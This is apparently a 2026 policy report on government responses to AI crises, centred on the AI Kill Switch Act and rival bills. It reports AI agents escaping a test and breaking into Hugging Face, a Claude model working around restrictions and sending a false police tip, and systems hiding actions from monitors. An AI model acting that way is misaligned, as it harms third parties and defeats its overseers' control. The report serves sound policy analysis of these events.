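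*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within days. Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were asking for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

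Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to test advanced models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes their letter to congressional leaders, which relied more on the summer's incidents than on Coxon's prediction. The senators wrote that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger. The Hugging Face breach had produced no law in July, but it gave the senators an example to use in September. DeLeo and colleagues describe this kind of build-up.

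The vote did not happen. The House had only four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action before then. He said companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would give China the lead. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Members of Congress who wanted a law disagreed on which one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to advance. The broadest bipartisan proposal, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and safety groups. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was still working on a different bill and had not published it. Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation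 at their policy lunch that week. Some Democrats were already talking about it as a task for 2027, when they hoped to control at least one chamber.

The warning also had limits as a focusing event. It was sudden, and everyone heard it at the same moment, but Coxon was reporting a belief that was already common in the industry. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Members of Congress could dismiss a forecast, but they could not have dismissed a bank failure. Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment", and the people who decide what gets a vote evidently did not see September as one.

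### Government websites and broken cryptography

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction that should have stopped it. In one case in July, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal. Once again the remedy came from the developer, which suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

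The December shock began when Anthropic and OpenAI privately told government officials that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the exact dates of the discoveries. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cyber offices announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting systems in use, and that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to move to newer encryption faster. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice the same day.

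The announcement did not identify a broken algorithm, and it came two days after Anthropic had disclosed a different, impractical attack on the newer standards. Security experts struggled to work out how bad the news was, and Bitcoin plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a coordinated effort on 5 December to calm people. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies confirmed that they had found the weaknesses separately and said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded AI companies of promises they had made in what he called the White House Accord.

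Some of the cooperation was less public. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report from 6 December that the NSA had already stopped AI research on cryptography at the companies and proposed rules for future work. Soghoian, a specialist in privacy and security, thinks the halt is unwise and will not work. He wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government instead of the NSA, and he wants independent cryptographers to receive briefings they can discuss openly. The companies had also argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same flaws. Secrecy gives defenders time to replace weak systems, but voters and most legislators then have to take the government's word for how serious the problem is.

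### Why did the executive branch move first?

| Shock | Federal response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early April | Executive Order 14409, 2 June | About 2 months |
| Release of Fable 5, 9 June | Export-control letter, 12 June | 3 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure of the breach, 21 July | Hawley's investigation, September | About 7 weeks |
| Staff warnings, 8 September | Push for a vote on an existing bill, by 15 September | 1 week |
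| Cryptographic weaknesses, reported privately | Agency warning, 2 December | Companies withheld the dates |

The fastest response with a known starting date used an existing power against a single company and needed only one cabinet secretary's signature. The executive order also needed no votes, but it took longer because several agencies had to share the work. Members of Congress had bills to promote within a week of Coxon's post, but by early December none of the frontier AI bills had become law.

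Acting quickly had drawbacks in each case. The June letter contained no technical standard that other developers could follow, and Commerce withdrew it after 18 days. A later president can cancel the executive order as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

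These quick measures may also have weakened the case for a law. Trump argued in September that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and the June letter gave some support to that claim. Hawley, by contrast, was glad that the administration was already testing models informally, but wanted a statute so that the testing would continue.

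## Which AI crises are most likely to force action next?

The shocks of 2026 prompted the US executive branch to act several times but led to no federal law. Predicting which crisis will force action next therefore requires estimating both how likely an event is and how likely governments are to respond with more than statements. Researchers have published several lists of possible events and some forecasts of their likelihood, but very few have tried to estimate how governments would respond.

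### What is on the published lists?

Wilkinson and colleagues sort possible crises by cause, using three categories from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Malicious use includes engineered pathogens, and coups that combine automated propaganda, impersonations of national leaders and cyberattacks. Malfunctions include an autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target and starts an international conflict, or a failure that spreads through a power grid or financial system. Systemic crises arise because so much depends on a few companies. If the major AI providers all failed at once, banks, hospitals and food distribution could stop. One crisis may also set off another. For example, a cyberattack could cause a market panic.

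*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes three developments that would be harder to deal with than Mythos was. The first is a model that helps criminals or hostile states make biological or chemical weapons. A few weeks' head start may have been enough for software companies to patch the flaws Mythos found, but developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take much longer. The second is a dangerous open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Attackers can remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it once it has been released. The third is a shortage of computer chips, perhaps caused by a conflict over Taiwan, at a time when the US armed forces depend on AI. By then the government could not recover the chips it had let companies sell abroad.

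*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) plans for a system that escapes human control, a foreign power that steals a model, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* covers biosecurity, cyber operations, nuclear stability and military decisions. All four lists include biological danger. Sudden job losses get little attention, probably because most people who write such lists work on security.

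### How likely are these events by 2030?

The most useful forecast is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts gave a median probability of 62 per cent, and the superforecasters 70 per cent, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. If such an event happens, both groups saw a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of about 16 to 18 per cent by 2031, but this is only a rough guide because they are medians of separate answers. The panel most often expected the cause to be an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by military systems.

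Forecasters on prediction platforms give much higher probabilities for smaller disasters. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In January 2025 its 136 forecasters put the chance at 80 per cent. In October 2025, people betting play money on Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* put the chance of a similar event at 45 per cent by the end of 2027 and 71 per cent by the end of 2030. The Metaculus question requires more deaths than the expert panel's question but only a hundredth of the damage, so the lower damage threshold probably explains much of the gap.

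An event could meet that threshold without prompting a government to act. The CrowdStrike outage cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, by the insurer Parametrix's estimate, but led to no law. The wording of some questions also allows odd cases. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of such questions, discusses the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when the Chinese AI firm DeepSeek became famous, which two of the questions do not clearly exclude.

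AI risk specialists gave higher figures for the largest disasters. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Assuming no new precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 per cent, and from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 per cent. With cost-effective precautions, both figures fell to about 12 per cent.

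In that survey, "catastrophic" could mean outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democratic norms. The categories overlap, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding them up. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as expert belief, which is different from a calibrated frequency. The numbers are better evidence of which dangers worry specialists than of when a crisis will come.

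There is less evidence on individual crises. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if language models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. The estimate fell back close to 0.3 per cent when respondents assumed that synthetic DNA orders were screened and models had added safeguards. Respondents did not expect models to have such abilities before 2030, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that models already had some of them, which makes the 1.5 per cent estimate more relevant.

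There is a forecast of the trend in cyberattacks, but no good forecast of a single disabling attack. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel expected losses of $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid.

Forecasts about work have a similar gap. The Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed economists and other groups between October 2025 and February 2026 for the paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median respondent expected only a small fall in US labour force participation by 2030. If AI progress is rapid, the economists' range for that year is 54.7 to 62.3 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent in 2025, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. At the low end, many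 millions of people would leave the workforce, but a figure for 2030 doesn't show whether they would leave gradually or within a few months.

A small loss of control already happened in July 2026. Manifold's market *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* gives a 3 per cent chance of a disastrous one causing a million deaths by 2030, but so few people have bet on it that the estimate is weak evidence.

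No good forecast exists for the theft of a frontier model, a military accident or a market crash caused by AI. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* projects how well leading developers will protect their models up to December 2027, but only within one imagined scenario. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought security at many AI companies was still closer to that of a university or a start-up. The International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews research on many of these dangers but doesn't give its own probabilities.

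Counts of past incidents do not fill these gaps. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) extrapolates from a record of incidents and hazards that ended in October 2024. It projects about 1,000 a month worldwide by 2030 in its middle scenario and more than 2,500 in its worst. Few of those would reach a head of government.

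The expert panel did forecast one kind of government response, a restriction on the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Its median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would impose one by 2030, and a 25 per cent chance by 2028. The panel thought such a restriction about three times as likely, by roughly 2030, as a disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. Forecasters who expected a restriction early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, so they evidently believe that a model's abilities can prompt a government to act before anyone gets hurt. The export-control letter of June 2026 arrived two days after the survey closed, and it did not count as such a restriction because Fable was already on sale.

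### What would make a government act?

Earlier disasters and scandals suggest five conditions that make a quick response more likely. The first is visible harm, because near misses rarely become news. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht imagines an AI agent that orders pathogens from sellers who grow suspicious at the last moment. The incident would be alarming in a presentation, but few newspapers would put it on the front page.

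The link to AI also has to become clear while people are still paying attention. Having someone to blame makes action more likely, although when only one company is at fault, the disaster can look like that firm's mistake, as happened with Equifax. Harm to powerful groups adds urgency, as in 2008, when falling share prices changed votes in the House. And officials need a legal power or a bill they can use immediately.

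The table rates eight crises on these conditions, each crisis serious enough to make the news or alarm officials. The ratings are the author's reading of the evidence, and a reasonable person could rate several of the crises one step higher or lower.

| Crisis | Visible harm | Clear link to AI | Someone to blame | Powerful groups hurt | Power or bill at hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
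| Cyberattack | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Biological attack | Strong | Weak | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Market crash | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Sudden job losses | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Military accident | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Theft of a model | Weak | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Credible warning without harm | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial |

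A cyberattack on infrastructure looks the most likely of the eight to force action. The expert panel named cyberattacks among the most likely causes of a major disaster, and an attack could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices within hours. The US government has already used export controls in response to a model's hacking ability. But AI's role in an attack can be hard to identify. Leicht notes that a more convincing phishing message or a larger botnet looks like the work of a skilled gang, so officials may respond with rules on network security rather than on AI models. A developer's records could show much sooner that its model was used, but not if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

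A biological attack is less likely but would frighten governments more. Its origin might stay uncertain for years, as COVID-19's has, and Leicht expects intelligence reports on the origin to appear after political interest has faded. Emergency health powers would help officials contain the outbreak but would do nothing about an AI model that had helped cause it.

Central banks and regulators can intervene within a day of a market crash, and legislators may follow when people's savings lose value. They would first try to rescue the markets. If the crash began with AI companies' shares, some politicians would want to support the industry rather than restrain it.

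Job losses may come too gradually to be a focusing event. Leicht describes consulting and software firms hiring slightly fewer people each year. If a sudden wave did come, unions and employers would probably lead the debate, and governments could extend unemployment benefits faster than they could deal with the cause.

After a loss of control, the developer's own logs can show what happened, as they did in July. By late August, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. These events embarrassed the developers but did little visible harm to the public. Some governments at least have a procedure for the next one. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds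 that duty's scope legally uncertain. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports.

A military accident could kill people publicly, but the armed forces would hold the evidence and might blame a human operator. A country could change the orders it gives its own forces, but any broader remedy would need its rivals' consent. The theft of a model, by contrast, would cause no damage that voters could see, but security officials would treat it as a gain for a foreign power, and they could already use laws on espionage, sanctions and exports to respond.

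Warnings that come before any harm have had mixed results. The September staff warnings did not lead to a vote in Congress, while Mythos and the cryptographic discoveries prompted federal agencies to act. Officials seem to respond more readily to what a model can already do than to a prediction. But they depend on developers to disclose those abilities, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that the government's treatment of Anthropic has made disclosure less attractive. A company that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell an administration that could ban it.

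### Will there be a useful warning at all?

Some people who fear losing control of AI think nobody should count on a smaller disaster to alert the world first. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to stop it. Any AI disaster that humanity survived would therefore come from a much weaker system, it argues, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for instance, AI companies might argue that they had to hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

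People may also explain early failures away. AI systems have already tried to escape in laboratory tests, but only occasionally and in contrived conditions, and each new attempt is less newsworthy than the last. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding too high a standard of evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect some risks systematically. The book's website gives the example of COVID-19. Researchers still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, but the possibility alone did not lead governments to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses.

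In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, describes how the confusion might develop. In her scenario, an AI that controls intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore concludes that people recognise a warning only if they already know what it would mean and what to do next.

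Leicht worries that good safeguards may stop amateurs, so that the first successful misuse comes from a determined group and does enormous harm. Leicht also worries that the first shock may be a side issue, such as a deepfake that causes a stock market panic. Politicians would then form their positions and write laws around deepfakes, and a later, more relevant disaster would change fewer minds.

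The main reply is that after a warning, reformers can ask governments to respond to a failure that has occurred instead of acting on a forecast. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that governments are often reactive by design. They find it much easier to respond to a failure, and more people support them when they do. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute panel likewise expected warning events to bring protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that a minor disaster could lead to strong measures if politicians already wanted them, as when the United States used the September 11 attacks to justify invading Iraq. A commenter on Elmore's essay says the release of ChatGPT set off a burst of policymaking without any disaster, although little of it lasted.

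The events of 2026 support parts of both positions. Warnings did come, and the Hugging Face breach strengthened the case senators made in September, which counts against Leicht's idea that only the first shock matters. But none of the warnings produced a federal law. A series of small incidents also cannot refute the argument about a decisive first failure, because that argument concerns systems able to defeat any attempt to stop them.

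Forecasts of the policy response to a true catastrophe are also pessimistic, though they are very weak evidence. In December 2024, the 22 forecasters on Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) gave a 69 per cent chance that the response would be insufficient. Leicht suggests addressing at least one of these problems by investing in ways to trace AI's part in a disaster quickly, so that investigators could report it while legislators were still deciding what to do.

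## What would fit a model that escapes its developer's control?

A loss of control is one of the few AI crises for which members of Congress have already written a complete bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Other bills would have the Commerce Department oversee model testing and block dangerous models. Governments also have older powers, most of which legislators wrote for other purposes.

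### The AI Kill Switch Act

The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, the last day of the intrusion at Hugging Face and three days before anyone announced it, so the sponsors could not have written the definitions with the intrusion in mind. They already had their solution when the problem became public, much as Kingdon described. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), they presented the bill as an answer both to the intrusion and to the situation in June, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

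The bill applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

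Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to issue a rule on shutdown capability. Each covered company would need to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. CISA would have to consider including graduated, milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a service that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would also publish voluntary shutdown standards, due three months after the rule.

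The government could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
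- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.

The secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could then order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn users where it could. CISA would check that the company had complied, and the secretary would report to Congress.

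A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The secretary could impose fines of up to $20 million a day for breaking an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, but would have to offer a hearing first.

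### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

If Congress had passed this text before July, the breach would have fit poorly into the first three categories. The intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, which would be hard to value at $100 million. Nobody had told the agents to stop, so there was no such instruction for them to sabotage. Concealment might apply, but only if OpenAI's logs showed that the agents had hidden their work from its monitors.

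That leaves the loss-of-control category, which requires an unintended goal. The agents broke into Hugging Face to find help with their test questions. OpenAI wanted them to answer those questions, so its lawyers could argue that the agents had pursued an intended goal by unintended means. The bill gives altering safety restrictions without permission as an example of losing control, which describes the escape well. But the example only illustrates the definition, and a court might still require an unintended goal.

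The bill's exception for testing creates a second difficulty, though it probably would not protect OpenAI. Red-teaming under the bill takes place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI no longer had once its agents reached the internet, and Hugging Face's live systems were never part of the test. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its agents were still in a structured test when they broke into Hugging Face. California's SB 53 has a narrower exception in its rule on models that deceive their developers, covering only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Similar wording in the federal bill would remove most of the doubt, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability and had not set out to make its agents attack another company.

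It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models. The sponsors blamed the breach on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI says an unreleased research model did most of it. The bill applies only to companies that offer "such technology" to others and earn money from it. If that phrase refers to each model separately, the bill doesn't cover a research model with no customers, however much it cost to train. The research model would be covered if the phrase refers to a company's large models in general, because OpenAI sells other models. The sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence on internal use.

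Even on the most favourable reading, the government could not have acted in advance, because the secretary may issue an order only on finding that a covered incident "has occurred". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, described it as empowering the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But credible risk appears only in the graduated scheme that CISA must consider when it writes its rule. The bill also would not have replaced the June letter to Anthropic, because officials feared what people might do with a jailbroken Fable, but no covered incident had taken place.

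Reporting would have been slow too. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, so the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public.

The bill also has no sunset clause for the power and no expiry date for individual orders, so a company could remain shut down until the secretary lifted the order or a court intervened. It sets no deadline for the secretary to report to Congress. It requires companies to have a way to shut down but not to rehearse it. CISA would have to write rules, inspect data centres and judge whether a model had pursued the wrong goal, but the bill provides no money for this work, and the agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The proposal therefore has a legal text and a responsible body but lacks the resources to be implemented, and its most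 relevant trigger would be open to dispute.

### Would anyone have had to report it?

State law might not have required a report. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach caused neither. The law's rule on deception might apply, depending on how the agents got out. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The federal draft did not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable, but it omitted the deception rule.

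Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-model part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that this took only seven weeks. According to the essay, the new bill covers four kinds of reportable incident, three of which do not require any harm to have occurred, and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting. That limit would suit a loss of control better than the Kill Switch Act's 15 days.

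Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous activity within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The Commerce Department would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours, which would at least inform people who can hold a hearing. In September, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained to the Senate that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

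A reporting deadline is of little use until everyone agrees on what to report. Congress passed its law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the law still lacked a settled definition of an incident four years later. Legislators could avoid this by writing a short list of reportable incidents into the statute. An AI system gaining unauthorised access to a computer outside its developer's control would be a good first entry, because investigators can check it from logs without deciding what the system was trying to do.

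### How do the broader bills compare?

The FRONTIER Act has been revised since July, and Trahan's new version lacks Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act a day earlier, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

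| Proposal | Who decides | Who tests the models | When the government can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | No routine testing | After a covered incident |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New Commerce regulator | Independent verification organisations | When a model is judged dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Independent verification organisations | Before release, by refusing approval |
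| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce secretary | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal or external use, or by emergency order |

The SAFE AI Act fits the July breach best because government evaluators would test a model before its own developer used it. MONITOR's licence applies at release, so it would not have covered OpenAI's research model. The July version of FRONTIER could have covered such a model, since Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes a power to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. In August, FRONTIER cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam responded to the breach by pressing for new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

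SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could then have sued OpenAI without waiting for officials to act. But a test before internal use would not necessarily have prevented the breach, because the agents escaped during a test. The evaluators would need to check how well a model is isolated before testing its abilities.

Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, companies would not face the main requirements until September 2028. In the meantime, the secretary could stop a model but would not have the evaluators who were supposed to advise on when to do so. The Kill Switch Act sets a faster schedule, with rules due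 in 90 days and no delay before the emergency power takes effect. However, 90 days is very little time for an agency to write technical rules from scratch.

Who decides also affects how far people would trust an order. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another essay on LessWrong, notes that under the July text, the commerce secretary would appoint the under-secretary in charge without Senate confirmation. The earlier Great American AI Act gave the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's existing testing centre. That act authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a testing requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. It adds that, with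 roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building up a private industry of assessors.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the draft would allow action before any incident. But the threshold is so high that the July breach would probably not have met it, even if officials had seen it coming. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably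 make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

The disagreement over state law that hurt the Great American AI Act has become less of an obstacle. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Act the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its override of state laws would make it harmful on balance. The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE proposal, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, "a floor – not a ceiling". In September, Senate negotiators were working on another text that would combine a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

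None of these proposals has become law. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Reintroducing theirs would give Lieu and Moran a chance to fix their definitions.

### What could governments do today?

In the United States, no statute clearly lets the government order an American company to stop running a model on its own computers. The June letter came closest, but export law governs who may receive a technology. The other emergency powers have similar limits:

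- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad. It would suit a stolen model in foreign hands better than one that escaped in California.
- The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders first and collect information from industry. President Biden used it to make developers report their safety tests. It is a law for getting companies to produce things.
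- Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communications in a war or under threat of one. Using it would cut off everyone on the network along with the model.
- CISA can issue emergency directives, but they bind only civilian federal agencies. It could tell those agencies to disconnect from a model without affecting anyone else's access.

Courts may offer a more precise tool. In April 2021 a federal judge let the FBI delete malicious code that hackers had left on hundreds of privately owned email servers, without asking the owners first. Investigators could seek a similar warrant to remove an AI agent that had installed itself on other people's machines, if they could find it. The administration also relies on informal pressure. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire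 external safety auditors.

The European Union has the clearest power over a model that is on sale. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can first demand documents and access to the model, and it can order the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation gives serious and substantiated grounds for concern. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026.

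Article 93 is designed for supervision and would be slow for a team facing an agent loose on the internet. The Act also excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, so OpenAI's research model might have fallen outside the European rules as well. Europe's reporting rules are stronger. Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer that has signed up must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies its own weights out. If a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the limit is two days.

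China can probably act fastest because its government needs less legal justification and has firmer control over networks. Its national emergency plan, which already covers AI incidents, has four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery). Since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have had to report major cyber incidents within an hour, and other network operators within four. Regulators can also suspend a generative AI service whose provider breaks the rules. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* found that China's response measures were further along than its measures for prevention and warning. Chinese officials might therefore move quickly once they knew of an escape, but have no better way than anyone else to detect it.

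### Plans for the first few days

A shutdown power would have been useless in July until someone noticed the escape, and OpenAI's staff took 11 days to notice it. Hugging Face found the intruder sooner but did not know whose it was.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, divides the response into detecting a loss of control, escalating it to the right people, and containing it. It recommends that developers and governments agree in advance on what counts as a warning sign, whom a developer must tell, and which containment measures it should have ready. In July, when each company held half the evidence, an agreed contact point might have ended the confusion days sooner. Hugging Face could have sent it the traces of its intruder, and every frontier developer would have had to check them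 against its own logs. Such a contact point would cost little and could begin as a voluntary arrangement.

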